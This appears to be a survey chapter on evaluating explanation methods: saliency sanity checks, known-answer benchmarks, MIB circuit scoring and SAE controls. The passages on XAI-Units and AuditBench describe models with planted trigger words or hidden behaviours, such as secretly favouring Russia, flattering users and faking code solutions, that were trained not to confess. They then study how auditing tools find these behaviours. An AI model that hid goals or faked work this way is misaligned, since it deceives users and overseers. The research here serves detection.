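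Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model's weights. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by GradCAM's. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The order of the pixels stayed similar when they were ranked by absolute score, but with the signs kept, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

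A linear model shows how this can happen. With weights (3, −2) and the input (10, 0.1), gradient times input gives 30 and −0.2. If scrambling changes the weights to (−1, 4), the result is −10 and 0.4. Both explanations are exactly right for their models. They rank the two inputs in the same order by absolute value, because the first input value is so much larger than the second, but in the opposite order when signs are kept.

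In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the verdict also depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and accurate maps for the two can look alike. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which an accurate map should differ between the two networks. In one task, each input combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed. The evidence consists mostly of example maps, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what the network has learned.

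Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more serious problem: pure noise gets an excellent score. A common measure in this test is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where σ_AB is the covariance of patches A and B, the other two σ terms are their variances, and C is a constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero as long as C is small. The test then records a large change, which counts in the method's favour. Gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise, which may explain part of their success.

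Binder and colleagues also showed that parts of an accurate map should sometimes stay the same when a network's upper layers are scrambled. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layers, trained or random, can make the output depend on it, so the lake should score zero both before and after scrambling. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods on the scrambling test but better on a removal test that blurred parts of the picture. This disagreement doesn't prove that the scrambling test is wrong, because removal tests also have faults. But the result for noise does show that a bigger change is not a sign of a better method.

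Researchers still run the test, but with more caution. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM from it because of Binder and colleagues' objections. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls the test a complementary diagnostic. For SplitLRP, one of that paper's own methods, the explanations before and after scrambling the last three layers of an image network had a rank correlation of about 1.00 but an SSIM of only about 0.45 to 0.56.

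In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the measures conflict even more. After full scrambling, the image model's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests that almost nothing had changed. But the top 10% of patches in the two maps had an overlap of 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a similarity of 0.995, even though they rank the two patches in opposite orders.

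The test can help identify methods that may ignore the model. An evaluator should scramble all the layers, keep the signs in the maps where they are meaningful, and check whether the top features before and after scrambling overlap more than they would by chance. If a method's maps still hardly change, the evaluator should have a good explanation before including it in the comparison. Evaluators should not rank the methods that pass by how much their maps changed.

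### Reading the answer off a simple model

A linear model has an answer that anyone can read, so the evaluator can compare explanations with an answer key. Agarwal and colleagues do this in *OpenXAI* with several scores, including two taken from the work on disagreement between methods. Let e be the explanation, g the key, T_k the set of top k features, and e₍ᵣ₎ the feature that e puts in place r. *Feature agreement* and *rank agreement* are then:

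$$\text{FA} = \frac{|T_k(e) \cap T_k(g)|}{k}, \qquad \text{RA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\bigl[e_{(r)} = g_{(r)}\bigr]$$

Suppose a credit model adds up four features, each measured as a distance from the average applicant:

| Feature | Coefficient | This applicant's value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Savings | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Years in job | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
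| Years at address | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the coefficients are the answer key, the top three features are income, savings and job, in that order. A method that reports contributions ranks savings first, address second and job third. Two of the three features match, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only job has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is 1/3.

The method loses marks even though all its numbers are correct. Income has the largest coefficient but contributes little here, because this applicant's income is nearly average. Someone who asks why the applicant scored 6.4 points above average needs the contributions.

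This matters for the published results. On HELOC, a set of home-equity credit applications with 23 features, Agarwal and colleagues explained a logistic regression model and got these scores:

| Method | Feature agreement | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.029 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 |
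| Random | 0.149 | 0.046 |

The methods are evidently scored against the model's coefficients, because the gradient of a logistic regression ranks features exactly as its coefficients do. Integrated gradients can match the coefficients only if the implementation skips the usual multiplication by each feature's distance from the reference. SHAP's below-random score on rank agreement isn't evidence that it explains the model badly, because SHAP estimates each feature's contribution to the prediction, and the coefficients it was scored against are slopes.

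The order reverses when the key is made of contributions. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) object to gradients as a key because a feature can have a negative gradient and still make a positive contribution, as a feature with a negative coefficient does when its value is below average. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, their paper, uses models that add up separate terms, each of which may be complicated, and takes the value of each term as the key. If a term combines several features, its value is compared with the sum of the scores the method gives those features. SHAP did better than LIME and the other methods tested, though all got worse with more features and more interactions. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) also uses contributions for its linear data, multiplying each weight by the feature's difference from its average.

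That key has a different weakness, because it comes from the formula that generated the data, while the methods explain a network trained on the data. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if the labels depend on features A and B, but C and D are correlated with them, an accurate model may use C and D instead. An explanation that correctly names C and D is then scored as wrong. Their data generator avoids this by making the features independent of each other within well-separated clusters.

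They direct this criticism at XAI-Bench, from *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021). XAI-Bench uses data with a known distribution, so exact conditional Shapley values can be computed for the trained model. In one test with correlated features, SHAPR, a version of SHAP designed for such features, had a correlation of 0.930 with these values. SHAP had 0.810, LIME 0.711 and random scores 0.004. breakDown came last with −0.127. It came first on monotonicity, which checks whether features affect the output in the order of their ranks, but this means little because it scored 0.562 and random scores got 0.525.

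SHAPR's lead is also less impressive than it looks, because SHAPR estimates the same conditional values that serve as the answer key. As in the earlier example of the salary and the guarantor, conditional values can credit a feature the model never uses. Liu and colleagues recommend the other version of Shapley values for explaining why a model refused a loan, and their library supports both.

Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Compare-xAI*, check for patterns that any reasonable attribution should show, instead of comparing scores with an exact answer key. For example, two features that play the same role should get equal scores, and pixels at the edge of a digit image should get no credit because they are always black. No method passed all of the more than 20 tests. These tests are fairer than an exact key to methods that measure different quantities, but they can't show how large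 an error is.

### Networks built by hand

Once the answer key is fair, linear models are too easy to reveal differences between most methods. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) therefore set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network shows one kind of behaviour. They compute the answer key by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero. The table gives each method's mean squared error, so lower is better. The numbers are comparable only within a row. Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling are two ways of estimating Shapley values.

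| Behaviour | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Kernel SHAP | Shapley sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| A value of zero matters | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical "and" | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.064 |
| Logical "or" | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.352 | 0.010 | 0.064 |

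The large error in the third row is another case of the black-pixel problem. Gradient times input assigns zero to any feature whose value is zero, even when that zero is informative, as it would be for a patient's heart rate. In the second row, the cancelling feature makes the gradients inside the network zero, so gradient methods assign no importance to either feature.

The two Shapley columns should be nearly the same, but Kernel SHAP's error on "and" is about 35 times the other's. The gap probably comes from the number of samples or other settings, not from the definition of Shapley values. A known-answer test therefore evaluates one implementation with particular settings, and its result may not hold for another version of the same method.

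Such a test can also reveal a bug in a method's implementation, which anyone who ranked the methods without looking into outliers would mistake for a flaw in the method. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, had an average error of 62.9 on a network where a correct method should get zero. Lee and colleagues traced this to the attribution library Captum. When explaining probabilities, Captum applied a correction that DeepLIFT's inventors had meant for logits. With the correction in the right place, the error was 0.000.

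### Planted words

Hand-built networks are tiny, so researchers who want a larger model with a known answer train a mechanism into one. In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) picked two words at random and changed the training labels of every review that contained both. If the words are "cotton" and "candy", the model learns to call any review with both words positive, even if the customer was unhappy. A good explanation of such a prediction should include both words. If its top three words are "cotton", "ruined" and "day", its recall is 50%, because it includes only one of the two.

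Sippy and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and a greedy method that removes the words whose absence changes the output most. They used three sets of reviews and five kinds of classifier, and kept a model only if it followed the planted rule on at least 90% of the relevant texts. The greedy method had the highest or near-highest recall on most of the classifiers that people can't read directly, but LIME and SHAP did better on decision trees.

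They found the greedy method's success surprising because it ignores interactions between words. But removing words one at a time works well here because the planted rule needs both words, so removing either one undoes it. The method would fail if either word were enough on its own, as with the salary and the guarantor. The result is therefore good evidence of how the method handles "and" rules, but only weak evidence for other kinds of rule.

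Correlated words are another risk. If "candy" always appears with "sweet", the model may learn "sweet", and a method that correctly identifies "sweet" will score lower. Sippy and colleagues repeat the test with several random pairs of words to average out such accidents. They trained the stained models themselves, so an evaluator who isn't training models can use this test only with stained models that others have published.

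*XAI-Units* includes a similar test for language models. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. They made two versions, one of which obeys the trigger more reliably but is worse at other tasks. The scores show how much of the attribution fell on the trigger:

| Method | Ordinary version | More reliable version |
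|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Occlusion got a perfect score on the reliable version, where removing one word removes the whole behaviour. Integrated gradients almost completely missed the trigger, perhaps because the points on its path between two words' embeddings don't correspond to any word. In the first column, most of the differences between methods are smaller than the spread between prompts, so that column alone couldn't support a ranking. Lee and colleagues still take the fact that the order is the same in both columns as a sign of consistency.

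InterpBench offers small transformers trained to carry out known algorithms with known circuits, so an evaluator can check a proposed circuit part by part. Researchers test the scores used to evaluate SAEs in a similar way, on synthetic activations made from known features.

### Whether an explanation helps

A *prediction test* measures whether anyone can use an explanation, whereas finding a planted word shows only that a method can be right. A person or a second model sees one of the frozen model's answers, with or without an explanation, and predicts how the frozen model will answer a related question. The second question has to differ from the first, or the explanation could give the answer away. If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the explanation has removed a fifth of their errors, which fall from 30% to 24%. Mayne and colleagues scored language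 models' self-explanations this way and found that the explanations helped on balance.

The same with-and-without design can test whether a tool helps an investigator discover something. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. These include secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy, flattering users, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways and then trained the models in two ways not to confess, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. They have released all 56, so others can repeat the test without training anything.

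An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in each condition it had one additional tool. Each tool had 16 runs per model, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
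|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with openings from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text. SAEs and the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's activations into word predictions, gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles did somewhat better and beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often generated confessions to faults they didn't have, which wasted the agent's time.

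Internal tools did have some clear successes. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 runs with an activation oracle. However, Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model while developing the tools, so these results may overstate how well the tools work.

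In other cases, a tool gave the right clue and the agent failed to use it. For the model that fakes programming solutions, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. The overall result for SAEs is therefore evidence that this agent got little help from them, but not that their features were wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

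The design also limits what the internal tools could reveal, because the SAE and the oracle read activations from 50 general prompts and may have missed behaviours that appear only in special situations. A helper model wrote varied prompts for the text tools. Without the helper, those tools did no better than chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%. The comparison fairly tests the tools as Sheshadri and colleagues built them, but a better setup might change the ranking.

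### From planted mechanisms to ordinary models

*XAI-Units* shows how easily such results can change. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks as the hand-built ones. On the task where one feature cancels another, the error of integrated gradients fell from 0.175 on the hand-built network to 0.060 on the trained one, while the error of Shapley sampling rose from 0.055 to 0.068, so Shapley sampling went from clearly better to slightly worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients are exactly zero. The trained networks hadn't learned the task perfectly, so the known answer is only approximate for them, but the example shows that even a failure on a simple network may not carry over to other networks.

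The way a behaviour is planted matters too. In *AuditBench*, some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from sample conversations. To stop them confessing, Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models only on good examples of not confessing. The other half also learned from confessions marked as bad. These are the average effects of the five internal tools compared with chat alone:

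| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Good examples only | Within 1 point of zero |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Good and bad examples | −3.8 points |

Someone who tested only the models in the first row would have concluded that internal tools help. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out.

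A known-answer test is most useful when the planted mechanism resembles the one the evaluator suspects. A trigger-word test suits a bank worried that its model relies on one forbidden word, but it is much less informative about a model that combines hundreds of weak signals. The evaluator should also test several kinds of planted mechanism, preferably in models from the same family as the deployed one, and give little weight to a method's lead if it appears on only one kind.

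## Comparing circuits and learned features

Nobody knows the right circuit for an ordinary language model, so an evaluator can only check what the frozen model does when a proposed circuit works normally and the rest of the network doesn't. Mueller and colleagues built *MIB* to run this check the same way for many methods. Half of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits, and the other half compares methods for locating a single variable, such as the carry in an addition, among a model's activations. The models are small, from GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

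### How MIB scores a circuit

One task in MIB is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". MIB pairs every input with fixed counterfactual inputs, such as the same sentence with Mary as the giver, where the right answer is "John". To test a circuit, the evaluator runs the model on the original sentence but replaces the value of every connection outside the circuit with its value from the counterfactual. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit alone is enough for the task.

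Every patched value comes from a normal input, although mixing values from two inputs may still put the model in an unusual state. The pairing of each input with its counterfactual has to be fixed because it determines what the test measures. If the counterfactual replaced Mary with a random name, a circuit could pass just by scoring Mary above that name, without distinguishing the giver from the receiver.

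Let m be the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the counterfactual answer. N is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. The circuit's faithfulness is:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the full model favours "Mary" by 4 and the fully patched model favours "John" by 4, so m is 4 and −4. A circuit that favours "Mary" by 2 has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. A circuit can also score above 1. If it leaves out components that push the model towards "John", it might favour "Mary" by 6, which gives 10/8 = 1.25.

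Whether 1.25 is better than 1 depends on what the circuit is for. Someone looking for the components that help with the task would prefer it, but someone who wants to describe everything the model does would count it as an error of 0.25. Earlier papers often mixed these two aims under the name "faithfulness". MIB separates them into two scores, the *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) and the *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD):

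$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here C_k is the circuit the method finds when allowed to keep a share k of the model's edges. A higher CPR is better, and a CMD of 0 is perfect. Averaging over sizes removes the need to choose a cut-off for each method. MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and joins the points with straight lines.

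Four invented points are enough to show how the scores can disagree:

| Share of edges kept | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.24 | 0.44 |

For method A, the CPR is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85, where each term is the width of an interval times the average faithfulness across it. The CMD is calculated the same way, but uses the distance of each faithfulness value from 1. These distances are 1, 0.2, 0 and 0, so the CMD is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.15. Method B scores better on CPR but worse on CMD because its circuits do the task more strongly than the model itself.

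Both areas depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges make up half of the size range, while those with less than 1%, the only ones a person might hope to read, make up a hundredth of it. If a method's circuits recover nothing until they include more than half of the edges, its CMD is about 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is what random circuits score on GPT-2. For someone who needs a very small circuit, the faithfulness at that size is more informative than the area.

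### A common measure of size

Some methods select individual edges, while others select whole nodes or a few neurons within a node. To put them on one scale, MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, and part of a node as the same fraction of them:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C}\frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

N_u is the set of neurons in node u, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. If an attention head has 200 outgoing edges and the circuit includes a quarter of its neurons, the head adds 50 to the circuit's size. This convention is sensible, but it puts methods that choose whole nodes at a disadvantage, since every outgoing edge of a chosen node counts toward the size even if only one matters.

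MIB has a training split for finding circuits, a validation split for tuning, a public test set and a private test set. To get an official score, people upload their circuits, and the benchmark's server evaluates them on the private set. In the sentence task, the private set contains names and objects that don't occur in the public data, so a circuit tuned to particular names would do worse there.

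The private set protects against overfitting, but a high faithfulness score still doesn't show that the model needs the circuit. Like sufficiency for a rationale, faithfulness measures only whether the circuit alone is enough to reproduce the model's behavior.

### Which methods find the best circuits

These are some of the CMD scores, where lower is better. The last column instead gives the probability that a method ranks a true edge above a false one, measured on a model trained to contain a known circuit. Higher is better there, and chance is 0.5.

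| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen 0.5B, names | Llama 8B, names | Qwen 0.5B, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, edge by edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| With integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| With integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
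| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, whole nodes | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution and mask-optimisation methods do best. The two versions of attribution patching that use integrated gradients take the counterfactual as the reference input. The mask method uses gradient descent to learn which edges can be patched without changing the model's output. The frozen-weights rule therefore applies to it, but not to attribution patching, which has no learned parts.

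Exact patching did surprisingly worse on Qwen than attribution patching, which approximates it, and the gap was large. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it measures each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. But attribution patching also scores edges one at a time, so the smaller sample is the more likely explanation. The result is therefore weak evidence that the approximation is better, though it suggests that exact patching may be too slow to run on enough data.

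The type of patching used to find a circuit also affects its score. On GPT-2, attribution patching scored 0.03 when it used values from counterfactual inputs but 0.28 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark also tests circuits with counterfactual values. As with removal operators, a method may score better partly because it uses the same kind of values as the test.

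### Finding a single variable

In the other half of MIB, the evaluator starts with a hypothesis about how the model solves a task, such as that it computes a carry when adding two-digit numbers. The original input might be 17 + 25, where 7 + 5 produces a carry of 1, and the counterfactual input might be 30 + 47, where 0 + 7 produces no carry. Redoing the first sum with the carry from the second gives 32 instead of 42.

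A method claims that certain features of an activation hold the carry. The evaluator patches only those features from the counterfactual run and checks whether the model now answers 32. The score is the percentage of input pairs on which the model's answer matches the prediction. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers:

| Features | Answer letter | Position of the answer | Continent of a city | Carry |
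|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 95 | 79 | 75 | 31 |
| Neurons | 89 | 56 | 63 | 33 |
| Principal components | 63 | 55 | 63 | 33 |
| SAE features | 76 | 48 | 64 | 32 |
| The entire activation | 62 | 43 | 48 | 30 |

The first two columns come from multiple-choice questions. Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, probably did badly on the answer letter because they were computed from only about 100 examples. SAE features don't clearly beat neurons in any column. On the project's website, Mueller and colleagues describe SAEs as "high-variance" because they sometimes perform nearly as well as the best method and sometimes nearly as badly as the worst.

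Averaging over layers affects how large the differences between methods look. Even patching the entire activation scored 100% on the answer letter in its best layer, but that isn't very informative, because a patch late in the model can replace one answer with the other. The position of the answer is a harder test, on which distributed alignment search scored 96% in its best layer, neurons 76% and SAE features 57%.

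Every score in the carry column is at chance, so the column can't be used to rank the methods. Gemma splits numbers into single digits and may not use a carry, so a low score can mean that the hypothesis is wrong and there is no carry variable for any method to find.

### Is it a fair match?

Distributed alignment search has an advantage over SAEs because it learns from input pairs labelled with the predicted outcome. However, Mueller and colleagues also gave SAEs some help by training a mask on the labelled pairs to select the features that hold the variable. They did the same for neurons and principal components.

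The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fair because both use the same selection step and labels. It is good evidence that these SAEs did not provide better units than neurons for these variables. The comparison with distributed alignment search only shows which method to use when the variable is already known and labelled pairs are available. SAEs are meant for people who don't yet know what to look for and so can't run distributed alignment search, and MIB doesn't test that situation.

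A supervised search can also produce the predicted answers when the model doesn't use the hypothesized variable, just as a strong probe can learn a property that doesn't affect the model's output. This risk grows with the flexibility of the method. One could check for it by running the same search with a hypothesis known to be false. If the false hypothesis scores nearly as well, the search is creating the variable rather than finding it in the model.

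### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, turned MIB into an open contest in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods, eight for circuits and two for variables. All official scores come from the private test sets.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods into a hybrid that averages the edge scores from three kinds of attribution patching and from a learned mask that starts from attribution scores. A team led by Yaniv Nikankin kept the attribution scores but chose edges from them differently. They recomputed the scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign, since an edge that helps on one sample and hurts on another is an unreliable part of a circuit. They also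 chose a fixed share of the edges by highest positive score and the rest by absolute value. A third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

The hybrid and the edge-selection method have three combinations of model and task in common:

| Method | CMD (low is good): GPT-2 names, Qwen names, Qwen multiple choice | CPR (high is good): same order |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on inputs (existing) | 0.03, 0.02, 0.08 | 1.85, 1.63, 1.16 |
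| Integrated gradients on activations (existing) | 0.03, 0.01, 0.05 | 1.82, 1.63, 0.77 |
| Hybrid | 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 | 2.43, 1.88, 1.19 |
| Edge selection | 0.02, 0.01, 0.08 | 1.89, 1.71, 1.04 |

The hybrid has the highest CPR in all three. On CMD, the methods are so close that rounding could account for several of the differences. The path method did well on GPT-2, with a CPR of 2.24, but scored only 0.35 on the same task with Qwen. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the score.

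The table of results also has many gaps. Out of 11 combinations of model and task, the hybrid has scores on three and edge selection has scores on nine. Edge selection did badly on multiple choice with Llama, where its CMD was 0.45 and the existing methods' were between 0.09 and 0.16. The hybrid has no score for that combination and might have done badly there too, so the two methods' averages aren't comparable. Arad and colleagues caution that a missing score doesn't prove that a method needs a lot of compute, because teams may have run out of GPU access before the deadline.

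The organisers also didn't measure running time. The hybrid runs three attribution methods and trains a mask, so it takes more compute than any one of the methods it combines. The scores are not enough to judge whether an increase in CPR from 1.63 to 1.88 is worth that compute.

A method's published CPR and CMD can come from different sets of circuits. On the name task with Gemma, integrated gradients on inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. No single set of circuits can have both, because an average faithfulness of 3.20 is 2.20 away from 1, so the CMD would have to be at least 2.20. The circuits were presumably built by keeping the edges with the highest positive scores for CPR and the highest absolute scores for CMD. Using different circuits is reasonable because the two metrics measure different things.

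To locate variables, one team extended distributed alignment search with nonlinear functions during training. On Llama, the simpler of its two versions raised the score for a city's continent from 75% to 84% and the score for its country from 58% to 70%. The score for the carry variable barely changed, at 53% against 54%. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods may find variables that the model doesn't contain, and ask for more controls before anyone treats these gains as evidence of better explanations.

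The call for papers for the 2026 workshop (BlackboxNLP, 2026) includes a special track for reproducing published interpretability results, but no new circuit contest. It encourages entrants to add random baselines and report effect sizes. MIB's leaderboard has stayed open to new methods since the contest. One later method is RelP, which applies the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation to a model's internal components. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found it to be the best attribution method on MIB.

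### Circuits made of neurons or SAE features

Arora and colleagues also tested whether circuits need SAE features. Researchers had generally assumed that circuits made of neurons would be too large to be useful. The team traced how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are". They looked for the smallest circuit that preserved the choice when they replaced all other activations with their averages. They also checked that the choice disappeared when they replaced the circuit itself, a test that MIB omits.

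The result depended on which activations were counted as neurons. Earlier comparisons used the outputs of an MLP block. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the block, just before its last matrix mixes them together, and found circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, SAE features still had a small advantage. With RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of the ten they used for integrated gradients, the advantage disappeared, and about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly.

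This claim differs from MIB's, although both could be summarized as "SAEs are no better than neurons". MIB uses "neuron" for any single dimension of an activation, and most of its tests use the residual stream. Together, the results suggest that a comparison should include several kinds of plain features, because a weak choice of neurons can make an SAE look useful.

The verb task is simple and has only 40 held-out pairs for each of its four versions, so results on it are weak evidence about more complicated behaviour. Small circuits also aren't necessarily easy to interpret. When Arora and colleagues asked a chat version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method selected 257 neurons. They picked out by hand 23 with meaningful descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Weakening the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states,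 which is good evidence for that group's role but doesn't explain the neurons they left out.

### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction in the model's activations. If an SAE has learned real features of the model, it should clearly beat one whose features are random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They trained three kinds of control: one with a fixed random encoder, one with a fixed random decoder, and one whose decoder starts at random and can change only a little.

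The main results look bad for SAEs. The controls scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on *sparse probing*, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts.

The control that can change a little is much less random than its name, "soft-frozen", suggests. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction can then move by up to 37 degrees, far enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen controls are a better test of what random features can do, and they did worse:

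| Score | Fully trained | Decoder can change a little | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The editing test replaces some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. The frozen decoder's improvement over this baseline was at most about half of the trained SAE's.

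The interpretability score has a different weakness. One language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to guess which new texts will activate it. The score depends on when the feature is active, which the encoder determines. Controls with a random decoder still have a trained encoder, so their high scores aren't surprising. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

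Sparse probing gives the most damaging results. At one setting, an SAE with a completely random decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE, and an SAE with a random encoder scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck, so a good probing score is very weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

Korznikov and colleagues supported this with artificial data whose true features they knew. The data had 3,200 feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and they trained four kinds of SAE on it. In the more realistic version, where some features are much rarer than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, largely the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 43%.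 When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

This is good evidence that accurate reconstruction doesn't imply correct features. TopK did well in the easier version, though, so the result doesn't show that SAEs in general can't find them. The artificial features are also independent of each other, unlike those in real text. Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic data to be harder, but how much harder depends on how a real model arranges its features, which nobody knows.

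### What defenders can answer, and which controls are available

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, whose work is cited on the page for the BlackboxNLP (2026) reproducibility challenge, argue that SAEs are good for steering a model if the user selects the right features. That is a fair reply to the claim that SAEs are useless, but it doesn't show that the evaluation scores are reliable, because a feature can be useful for steering whether or not probing accuracy could have identified it as real.

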